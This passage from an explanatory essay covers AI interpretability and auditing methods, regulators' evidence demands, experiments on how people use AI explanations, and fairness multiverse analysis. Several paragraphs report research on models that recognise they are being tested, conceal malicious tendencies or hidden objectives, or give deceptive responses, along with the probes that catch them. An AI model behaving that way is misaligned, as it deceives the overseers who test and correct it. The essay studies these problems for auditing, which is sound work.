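Nobody could have discovered this from the answer, since both methods give 95. But the methods might fail differently. A poor estimate of the sum's size would tend to produce an answer with the right last digit, such as 85 or 105, whereas forgetting to carry gives 85 but never 105. A developer who believed the model's account would therefore look for the wrong mistakes. The example is small and concerns a brief description the model gave afterwards, not a long chain of thought it used to work out the sum, so it does not show that models' accounts of their reasoning are generally false.

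Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they wrote, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. An auditor can't investigate only the decisions on which the method works well. If applicants ask about 100 refusals and the method succeeds as often as it did for Lindsey and colleagues, she will have no useful explanation for roughly 75 of them.

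The addition example shows that two procedures can give the same answers by different means. The same can be true of a model and the replacement that researchers use to study it. Researchers check a graph by suppressing or strengthening internal features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as the graph predicts. These checks can confirm the links they test, but the original model may still have a link from tenancy to refusal even if the auditor finds none in the replacement.

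The graph leaves out some of the computation by design. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, a mechanism called attention determines which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at each step. The tracing method holds these attention patterns fixed, so it could show that the model used a sentence about a landlord but not why the model attended to that sentence.

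### From one token to a whole decision

Most circuit methods, including attribution graphs, explain the choice of a single token. This works for a one-word answer to a sum, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it approves or refuses a loan. If tenancy influenced the decision, it may have done so early, by leading the model to describe the applicant's finances as unstable. A graph of the final word "refuse" would lead back to that description and could miss what prompted it. Barez and colleagues say that researchers still find it hard to identify and summarise a computation that spans many tokens.

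Larger models take more computation to study. Barez and colleagues cite a figure of thousands of hours of processor time for training the readable replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider such training intractable at present for the most advanced models. Many recent models also send each token through only a few of their "expert" subnetworks. Patching an activation can change which experts the model uses afterwards, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched information from the effect of the change in experts.

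### Reading the words a model is ready to use

One recent method gives up on tracing every step and looks for concepts that the model could put into words. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would change the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

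J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

The researchers multiply a set of activations by J, then apply the step the model uses to turn its final layer into words. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

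Researchers have used the method to find things an auditor would want to know. When they tested the model's conduct, the lists sometimes contained "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lists included "secretly" and "trick". Because the researchers removed representations as well as reading them, some of these results are evidence of what causes the model's behaviour, not just of what its activations contain.

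The lens misses much of what the auditor would need for the full statement, though. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the part of the model's activity that the lens reads, the model could still speak fluently and draw many automatic inferences. If the model marks down tenants automatically, the word "tenant" might never appear in the list. The lens also works only with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several. In roughly the first third of the model, its output is mostly noise. The average over 1,000 texts describes what a representation tends to do, so the auditor would still have to intervene on a particular refusal to find out what the representation did in that case.

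Other tools for putting activations into words have a mixed record. Some use a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues cite research in which automated investigators predicted a model's behaviour no better with these tools than with transcripts of its conversations. In another study, researchers passed the standard tests for such tools without using the activations. A fluent description of a model's internals therefore deserves as much suspicion as a fluent chain of thought.

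### Competing explanations and standards for checking them

Even careful studies of a very small network can disagree. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how such a network had learned to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure that can describe, for example, the ways to reorder a set of objects. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued for a different mechanism. Lan and colleagues point out that both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. A third paper, in 2025, concluded that each was partly right. These researchers had the advantage of working with fully understood mathematics, which nobody has when studying how a model judges loan applications.

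Lan and colleagues want the field to develop standards that an outside auditor could apply. Some would be familiar from research on attributions, such as running a method on a scrambled model to check that its findings disappear. Others include testing an explanation on new kinds of input, reporting failures as well as chosen examples, and following up a probe with an intervention. Lan and colleagues also propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears, and a system that tracks which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. A hospital or lender that relied on a claim could then find out if a later study undermined one of the experiments behind it.

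These checks would catch many weak studies, but they might not show which of two explanations is right when both fit the evidence. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. Barez and colleagues propose measurements for part of this problem, including how well a finding holds up after a new random start or a rewording of the prompt, and whether people who read the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people who do not. They concede that running all the tests takes a lot of resources, and that the threshold for passing each one may be arbitrary.

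### What governments ask for and what auditors can check

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence of properties that nobody can yet verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary frameworks and one vetoed bill. For each, they compared the model access that its evidence seems to require with the access that independent evaluators routinely get, and they call the difference the audit gap. Each of the seven cases they discuss in detail included at least one claim that evaluators could not check. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, came closest to being fully checkable because it breaks many of its requirements into specific tests.

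The size of the gap depends partly on judgement, since laws rarely state what access an evaluator needs and Seth and Sankarapu had to infer it. Their underlying argument does not depend on that judgement. A model that hides an objective during a test can produce the same outputs as a model without one, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by their outputs, however many tests they pass. They accept that output tests are enough to settle other questions, such as whether a model has a capability or how much its error rates differ between groups. The auditor could check the lender's approval rates for tenants and owners without looking inside the model.

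Seth and Sankarapu consider internal evidence necessary but not yet sufficient for assessing hidden objectives and deception. They want evaluators with voluntary access to new models to be able to use probes and activation patching, and to compare a model before and after training. They also want legal texts to limit how much weight evidence from outputs can carry. Greater access would let more people test for problems that researchers know how to look for, but it would not by itself let them prove that a problem is absent, because a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect.

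### The value of a partial finding

An auditor can prove that something is present in a model without explaining most of how the model works. If careful tests show that changing the model's representation of tenancy reverses refusals, she has found a problem. Showing that tenancy has no such effect is harder, because she would have to rule out every way it could influence the model's decisions, including ways she has not found.

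Seth and Sankarapu describe two results that support using internal methods in this limited way. In the first, a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools and access to the data did much better at discovering a model's hidden objective than a team with neither, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the tools. In the second, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

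The usefulness of that accuracy depends on how common deception is. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, a probe that catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. Such a probe is good enough to choose responses for a person to examine, but not to decide that a particular response was deceptive. It might also do worse on forms of deception unlike those in its training data.

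Barez and colleagues likewise recommend studying a model's internals alongside testing its behaviour. Their main worry is false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception, and announces that there is none. They say such a team should report what it examined and limit its conclusion to that. They also note that researchers have largely not tested the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

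An auditor who followed this advice could still write something useful about the refused applicant. She might report that the model represented the missed payments and that removing this representation changed the refusal to an approval. She might add that replacing the representation of tenancy in the components she examined did not change the decision, and that those components accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the model's decisions on 500 test applications. The lender and the applicant would then know which claims she had tested and that the other 30 per cent of the variation remained unexplained.

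## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a lender's model marks applicants down for missed payments, and the lender starts showing loan officers this reason beside each recommendation. The explanation is faithful, but it improves lending only if the officers make better decisions with it. Researchers test this by giving people a task and a model's advice, showing some of them an explanation too, and comparing the results, though their conclusions depend a great deal on what they measure.

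### Four outcomes that can change separately

Researchers measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a system, and reliance by counting how often people follow its advice. To measure appropriate reliance, they also check whether each piece of advice was right, or they count correct final decisions instead.

In an invented example, explanations raise a loan officer's accuracy without helping her tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. She reviews 400 applications with a model that is right about 300 of them and wrong about 100. She accepts 70 per cent of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. She follows 210 correct recommendations and overrides 30 wrong ones, which makes 240 good decisions, or 60 per cent. Then the lender adds explanations, which she finds reassuring, and she accepts 75 per cent of the recommendations, again whether they are right or wrong.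 She follows 225 correct ones and overrides 25 wrong ones, which makes 250 good decisions, or 62.5 per cent.

The officer is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she catches five fewer of the model's mistakes, yet a researcher could truthfully report that explanations had raised appropriate reliance by 2.5 percentage points. Her score rose only because the model is usually right. If it had been right 40 per cent of the time, the same change in her behaviour would have lowered her score from 46 to 45 per cent.

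When decisions are yes or no and the advice is right 75 per cent of the time, the share of good decisions is

0.75x + 0.25y

where x is the rate at which people follow correct advice and y is the rate at which they override wrong advice. A point gained on x counts three times as much as a point lost on y, so the total can rise while people get worse at catching errors. Researchers have to report x and y separately to show this.

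Many experiments also ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 used this two-step procedure. Researchers can then calculate how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Ten of the 22 studies used measures of this kind. Another ten only compared the final decision with the advice. With that comparison, an officer who ignored the advice but had already reached the same answer is still counted as relying on it appropriately.

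### Apartment prices with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough early test of a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, and most of these people had help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, maintenance fee and distance from the subway.

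The model was a weighted sum, like the invented lender's formula. Some participants saw a version that used only two factors, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one that used all eight. Half of each group could see the weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction (with one exception), so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model. A fifth group worked without a model.

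In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each one, and then faced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between the prediction and their own estimate measured how far they deviated from its advice. The last two apartments were unusual and the model overpriced them, so the second gap also measured how well participants corrected its mistakes, with a larger deviation being better.

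People who saw the two-factor formula were clearly the best at simulating the model. With weights of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, they could more or less calculate its predictions themselves. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor version as a black box. Following it more would have improved their estimates, since its predictions were more accurate. They also said they were slightly more confident in the two-factor formula, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so their stated trust was higher even though their reliance was not.

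The last apartment, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, though few buyers would pay that much for them. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. For the other odd apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants with any model estimated the price less accurately than participants with none, and those who could see the weights were less accurate than those who could not.

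New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The results were much the same, except that the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant. People who saw all eight weights did worst at simulating the model, deviated most from its good predictions, and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

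### Information overload

In the third experiment, a thousand people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the gap between a person's first estimate and the model's prediction that the person closes when revising. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The measure distinguishes people who changed their minds after seeing the prediction from people who already agreed with it.

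The weight of advice was about the same for the visible two-factor formula and the hidden eight-factor one. Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference. The earlier harm from visible weights did not recur, and participants who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants first looked at each apartment without a formula beside it, so they had a chance to notice the three bathrooms. Another possible reason is that participants in the earlier experiments guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the formula guessed high, because the formula gave a high answer, and their own estimates may have stayed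 close to that guess.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-factor model, left out the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and were asked to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who saw a black box, so the guessing step cannot fully explain this difference. With the message, the two groups did about equally well.

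These results fit information overload, but the evidence is indirect because nobody recorded what participants were looking at. The message also nearly gave away the answer, and a hint that strong might have removed the difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. These suggestions are reasonable whether or not overload was the cause.

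The researchers could read the model's weight on bathrooms, so they knew that three bathrooms would produce an absurd price, and they used this to design the test. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Yet the same readable formula made the mistake harder for users to notice while they were pricing apartments one at a time. The users were lay people, though, and an estate agent might look at the bathrooms first.

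### Advice about used cars

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to use than a column of weights. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 German-speaking adults to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional car dealer. Each judged 16 listings, with advice that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had produced beforehand. Three car experts had set the correct answers.

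The researchers had asked the model about each car three times: once with only the photographs, once with only the specifications, and once with both. Every participant saw the overall advice based on both. Some also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, some saw short written explanations, and some saw everything. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

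| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 50.8% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 54.1% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice with explanation | 53.9% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| All of the advice with explanations | 58.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

The percentages are shares of all decisions, and the last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding. Participants with the fullest display made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest errors. This closely resembles the invented loan officer's result, and Mishra and colleagues give much the same description of it. They report that the groups differed in how often they followed the advice, with no sign that any group was better at recognising bad advice.

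Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.8) but override wrong advice less often (35.8 per cent, down from 41.9). Both changes were statistically significant. Explanations increased the following of correct advice by about as much, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but the fall in overriding wrong advice, from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, could be chance. Explanations may still make people worse at overriding wrong advice, since each participant saw only four pieces of it and the experiment could easily have missed a small loss. The overall gain in correct decisions from explanations was also only just significant, on a test that looked only for an improvement.

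Displaying the separate verdicts affected participants' decisions when the verdicts agreed, but had almost no effect when they conflicted. On listings where the verdicts agreed, displaying them made participants follow correct advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) and override wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. The verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes. In real systems, a conflict between sources may well be a sign of error, but participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they couldn't find out whether that was true here.

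Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't help people spot errors because they described how the system reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price still needs to know what similar cars sell for.

All four groups would have scored higher, at 75 per cent, if they had accepted all the advice. They overrode it in 30.5 per cent of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 106 experiments, which also found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Advice can still help people. In the apartment experiments, people with a model estimated ordinary prices better than people without one, though the model alone did better still. Mishra and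 colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but explanations added no further benefit.

A lender could take this as a reason to remove its loan officers and let the model decide. Whether that is sensible depends on which mistakes matter. An average does not distinguish a mispriced car from a loan refused because of another person's debts. An officer who corrects few errors overall may still be the only person able to correct that refusal.

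### Whether people read the explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found that most participants had hardly looked at them. The 283 people in their analysis predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion, and gave a final answer. Some suggestions came with coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text to explain which facts had influenced them.

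In one part of the study, an explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction or did not act on it. In 44.8 per cent of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest student in the set. Every participant had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them, and concluded that the test was a poor measure of whether participants took the task seriously. Quick answers were no less accurate than slow ones. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent on their own to 72.3 per cent with the AI. This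 is close to the AI's preset accuracy of 73 per cent, so they could have improved this much without learning anything from the explanations.

Skipping explanations can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a loan officer needs four minutes to check a recommendation properly, and one recommendation in four is wrong. She spends an average of 16 minutes checking for each error she catches. If she would lose less time than that by missing an error, she has no selfish reason to check. An explanation that cut the check to one minute would reduce the average to four minutes per error, and she might start checking. A list of attributions is unlikely to have that effect, because the officer can learn that missed payments lowered the applicant's score by 12 points and still not know whether the record of missed payments is right.

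Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues have studied how people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain. In Raees and Papangelis's account of this work, people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a mistake would have serious consequences, as with an unprofessional email to a boss, than when little depends on the answer, as in judging the mood of a tweet. On this view, explanations can reduce overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong advice, when they make checking easy and people have a reason to check. Experiments in which paid volunteers judge strangers' cars or grades often meet neither condition, so they may underestimate how much explanations could help people with more at stake.

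The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed are broadly consistent with this. Several methods that made people think harder improved appropriate reliance, including requests for a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which stops people from accepting advice straight away, for example by asking for their own answer first. Explanations that listed factors or showed similar examples had no clear effect. Difficult tasks made reliance less appropriate, since people without much expertise lean more on the advice when a task is too hard for them. Each of these findings rests on a few studies, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used lay people. Spillner and colleagues add that participants in an earlier comparison disliked cognitive forcing, so a lender's officers might look for ways around it.

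Another approach is to give people the evidence itself. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) had non-experts judge factual claims with the help of an AI system and let them open the evidence behind its verdicts. Participants consistently used this evidence, regardless of the type of explanation they saw or the system's level of certainty. They opened it less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but returned to it if the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. They also tried to judge the sources' reliability, even though the study deliberately left out the sources' names.

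A written explanation can thus replace a check that people would otherwise have made. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but if it is fluent and wrong, people may not notice anything that would prompt them to check the evidence. A link to the payment record would probably help the loan officer more than a paragraph about why payments matter.

### How far explanations raise stated trust

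Developers often hope that explanations will make people trust a system more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rises exactly in step with explainability, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The square of 0.196 is about 0.04, so explainability would account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

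The studies' results varied a good deal. I², the usual measure of this, was 78 per cent, which means that chance alone would explain only about a fifth of the variation. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. The link between explainability and trust is then almost absent in some settings and moderate in others, and a developer can't tell from the average which applies to hers.

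There is also reason to doubt the average, because it is unclear which studies went into it. Atf and Lewis say they excluded studies without the necessary statistics, including qualitative ones. Yet they describe 30 of the 90 as having measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and they do not explain how those studies yielded correlations. They class another 17 as being about data governance and ethics, an odd source for a correlation between explanations and trust. Less seriously, the paper gives the main result as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, and calls it moderate in some passages and weak in others.

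Even a sound correlation would not show that transparency causes trust, because people who already like a system may rate it as both clearer and more trustworthy. The figure also covers trust of any kind, including unwarranted trust.

### Accepting an unfavourable court ruling

Randomised experiments can show causation, and one on court rulings found a much larger effect. The UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes the study, by researchers at the school and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

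On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of respect.

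Respect matters even if it doesn't change the result, and a person who loses a case is owed reasons. Courts would also welcome fewer hopeless appeals. But the value of people being less inclined to appeal depends on how this effect compares between correct and mistaken rulings, and the press release doesn't include that comparison.

Suppose a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong one. Sixty per cent of the losers appeal if they get no explanation, and 45 per cent appeal if they get one. If the drop is the same for correct and wrong rulings, explanations spare the court 135 pointless appeals, but the number of wrong rulings that stand rises from 40 to 55. The 15 additional people left with wrong rulings feel better treated but are worse off. Their trust is also unwarranted, because it doesn't come from the court's reliability.

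Explanations could have the opposite effect when a ruling is wrong. Someone who learns that the AI relied on a debt she never had knows what to tell the appeal court, so she should become more likely to appeal. The results give some reason to doubt that the explanations in this study worked that way, since a general description of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as an account of the recommendation itself. General descriptions sometimes reveal a flaw, as when Australian benefit claimants learned how the government had estimated their incomes, but they contain nothing about the person's own case. If people mainly respond to the courtesy of an explanation, they will respond just as readily when the ruling is wrong.

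Responses to an imagined ruling are also weak evidence of what people do after a real one, when an appeal costs money and a lawyer may advise against it. A better test would show some participants a ruling with a mistake, such as a wrong date or a misread document, and others a sound ruling on the same facts. An explanation that helps people defend their interests should make them less inclined to appeal the sound ruling and more inclined to appeal the mistaken one.

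## Experiments that vary developers' choices

A loan officer who reads that missed payments lowered an applicant's score can't tell how the score would have differed if the lender had built the model another way. Developers can find out by changing a choice, rebuilding the model and comparing the results.

### From the problem to the test

Enni and Assent put eight questions to developers, each covering one category of design choice. The first category is the model's purpose, for which developers should state what data the model will work with, what task it will perform, why, and in what setting. For the invented lender, "Assess applicants" would be too vague, but "Rank first-time applicants by their likelihood of repaying a two-year loan, so that staff can decide whom to approve" is specific enough to rule out some choices, such as training the model on business loans.

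The lender then has to choose a definition of repayment for the model to predict. It could count every borrower who eventually cleared the debt, or only those who never paid more than 30 days late. A health system makes the same kind of choice when it predicts the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs. Many fairness researchers have trained models on a popular set of census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern note in *One Model Many Scores* (2024) that this arbitrary threshold strongly affects how accurate the predictions are for certain groups.

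After choosing training data, developers decide how to represent each factor. Suppose the lender records income in bands of 10 thousand and uses the middle of each band. An applicant who earns 39 thousand counts as earning 35 thousand and loses 2 points, while one who earns 31 thousand gains 2. An attribution for income would include those points without showing that they came from the banding.

The next three categories concern the algorithm, beginning with the type of model. Each type suits some patterns better than others, and Enni and Assent want developers to write down which patterns they expect. They give the example of image classifiers that people assumed recognised objects by shape, until experiments showed that they relied on texture. Once someone has stated an expectation, others can test it.

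The cutoff belongs to the seventh category, which covers how the system presents its output. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default. Lending to someone who repays with probability p is profitable on average if 1,000p > 4,000(1 − p), or p > 0.8. If a default costs 9,000, p must exceed 0.9. An applicant with an 85 per cent chance of repaying gets the loan in the first case but not the second, although the model's prediction is the same.

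In the last stage, evaluation, developers choose the test records and the measure of success. These choices influence which model the lender keeps and what the lender can claim about it.

### One task and 61,440 models

Varying one choice at a time can mislead developers, because its effect may depend on the others. Simson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every combination of a set of plausible choices. They used American census data to predict whether people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance, and they varied nine decisions:

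| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither | 4 |
| Which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numerical factors | 2 |
| How to group ages | 4 |
| How to group incomes | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to train | 4 |
| How to divide the records between training and testing | 4 |
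| Which cutoff to use | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. For each one, the researchers trained a model and calculated a measure of unfairness between racial groups called the equalized odds difference. It uses two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of insured people whom the model correctly predicts to be insured, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly predicts to be insured. For groups A and B, the measure is

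max(|TPR_A − TPR_B|, |FPR_A − FPR_B|)

If two groups have true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70 and false-positive rates of 0.20 and 0.05, the result is max(0.10, 0.15) = 0.15. With more than two groups, the researchers used the largest gap between any pair. A score of 0 means the rates are equal, and 1 is the worst possible score.

The 61,440 scores ranged from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 0.419 to 0.722 and correlated only weakly with the fairness score (0.19), so a developer could often have found a fairer model without losing much accuracy. A low score isn't enough to recommend a model, though. A useless model that predicts everybody is insured scores a perfect 0, because both of its rates are 1 in every group.

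The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in fairness each decision explained. The method of dividing the records accounted for 37.5 per cent, its interaction with the cutoff for 31.3 per cent, and the cutoff alone for 8.1 per cent. No other decision or combination reached 1 per cent. Leaving out race or sex, probably the first remedy many people would suggest, was not by itself among the ten largest contributors.

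Because of this interaction, a developer who varies one choice while holding the others fixed could draw the wrong conclusion about it. One of the cutoffs treated only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of people as uninsured, as an agency with a small budget might. This cutoff produced the least fair models when the researchers divided the records so that training and test sets had the same proportion of insured people. When they divided the records any other way, it produced the fairest models on average.

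Simson and colleagues were surprised that dividing the records mattered so much. This may be partly because their measure depends on the worst-treated pair of groups, and some groups were tiny. The smallest made up 0.01 per cent of the training data. If only two insured members of a group end up in the test set, that group's true-positive rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the score could change dramatically even if the model treated nearly everyone the same as before. The researchers repeated the whole analysis five times with different random divisions and got similar results. A single unlucky division is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the problem of tiny groups remains.

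Simson and colleagues also warn against generalising from one task about which decisions matter most. A lender would have to run its own analysis, but this need not take much computation. When they used a random 1 per cent of the combinations, about 614 models, they got almost the same estimates for the most important decisions.

### One model under 28 tests

In a second study, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated the models. They compared either every pair of racial groups or just the white majority with everyone else, kept or excluded small groups, and used either the full test set or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate each model.

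For 94.5 per cent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another. The researchers call the deliberate use of this freedom to choose the evaluation "fairness hacking".

Merging groups is one way to lower a model's unfairness score without changing the model. Suppose the model's true-positive rate is 0.80 for white people, 0.95 for a second group and 0.65 for a third, and its false-positive rate is the same for all three. Comparing every pair of groups gives a score of 0.30, the gap between the second and third groups. If those two groups have equally many insured people, merging them gives an average true-positive rate of 0.80 and a score of 0, although the rate for the third group is still 0.65.

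Small groups probably inflate the variation here too, especially in the tests on a single county. Even so, a regulator who receives one fairness score from a lender can't interpret it without knowing how the lender calculated it and what the other reasonable calculations gave.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

Simson and colleagues measured differences between groups, but design choices also affect individuals. Suppose the invented lender trains its model again on a slightly different random selection of its records. The weight for a missed payment changes from −8 to −9, and the weight for a year at the same address from 2 to 2.2. The income weight, the starting 20 points and the cutoff of 40 stay the same. Two new applicants have each missed one payment:

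| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years at address | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44 | 3 | 40.0, approved | 39.6, refused |
| Second | 23 | 8 | 39.5, refused | 40.1, approved |

The two models may be equally accurate overall but differ in other ways, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) define two models as equally good if they differ by no more than a chosen amount on each measure of performance. Such models show multiplicity if they differ by more than a chosen amount on something else that matters, such as their predictions, explanations or fairness.

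Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many people are affected by the choice between two models. Two models that each classify 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly make 100 mistakes each. They disagree on 80 applicants if they share 60 of those mistakes, and on 200 if they share none.

Multiplicity can also make a true explanation useless. The applicant whom the lender refused at the start, with two missed payments and three years at her address, would have passed with an income of 60 thousand. If she finds a job that pays that much but the lender has since switched to the retrained model, she scores 38.6 and the lender refuses her again. Ganesh and colleagues point out that such failures raise ethical and legal concerns, since she acted on advice that was correct when she received it.

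### What a person is owed when the choice was arbitrary

Ganesh and colleagues call a choice intentional if developers know its effect and want it, and conventional if they follow habit or convenience without knowing its effect. A choice is arbitrary if developers cannot predict its effect on the model, as with a random seed, the number that determines a program's random steps. Most choices are a mixture. The lender intends to penalise missed payments and may use a weighted sum because other lenders do, but whether a missed payment lowers the score by 8 points or 9 depends on which records the program happened to select.

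This is a problem for Vredenburgh's argument that people are owed the rule and the main reasons for it. The lender can tell the first applicant why it counts missed payments, but not why it deducts 9 points instead of 8. There is no reason for that choice, yet it helped turn an approval into a refusal. An honest lender would have to tell her that an equally good model would have approved her.

The lender could still justify its procedure. It might train many models and have a person review every application on which they disagree, or it might average the models' scores, which is called ensembling. Averaging gives both applicants 39.8 here, so the lender refuses both. The decision then depends less on a single training run. The applicants can still ask why the cutoff is 40, and the lender should have an answer, because a person chose that cutoff.

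How much justification people are owed also depends on what alternatives they have. Ganesh and colleagues borrow the example of a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin, and contrast court cases with hiring, where a rejected applicant can usually try other employers. They cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrariness in hiring is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, but that it may be worse if every employer makes the same decision.

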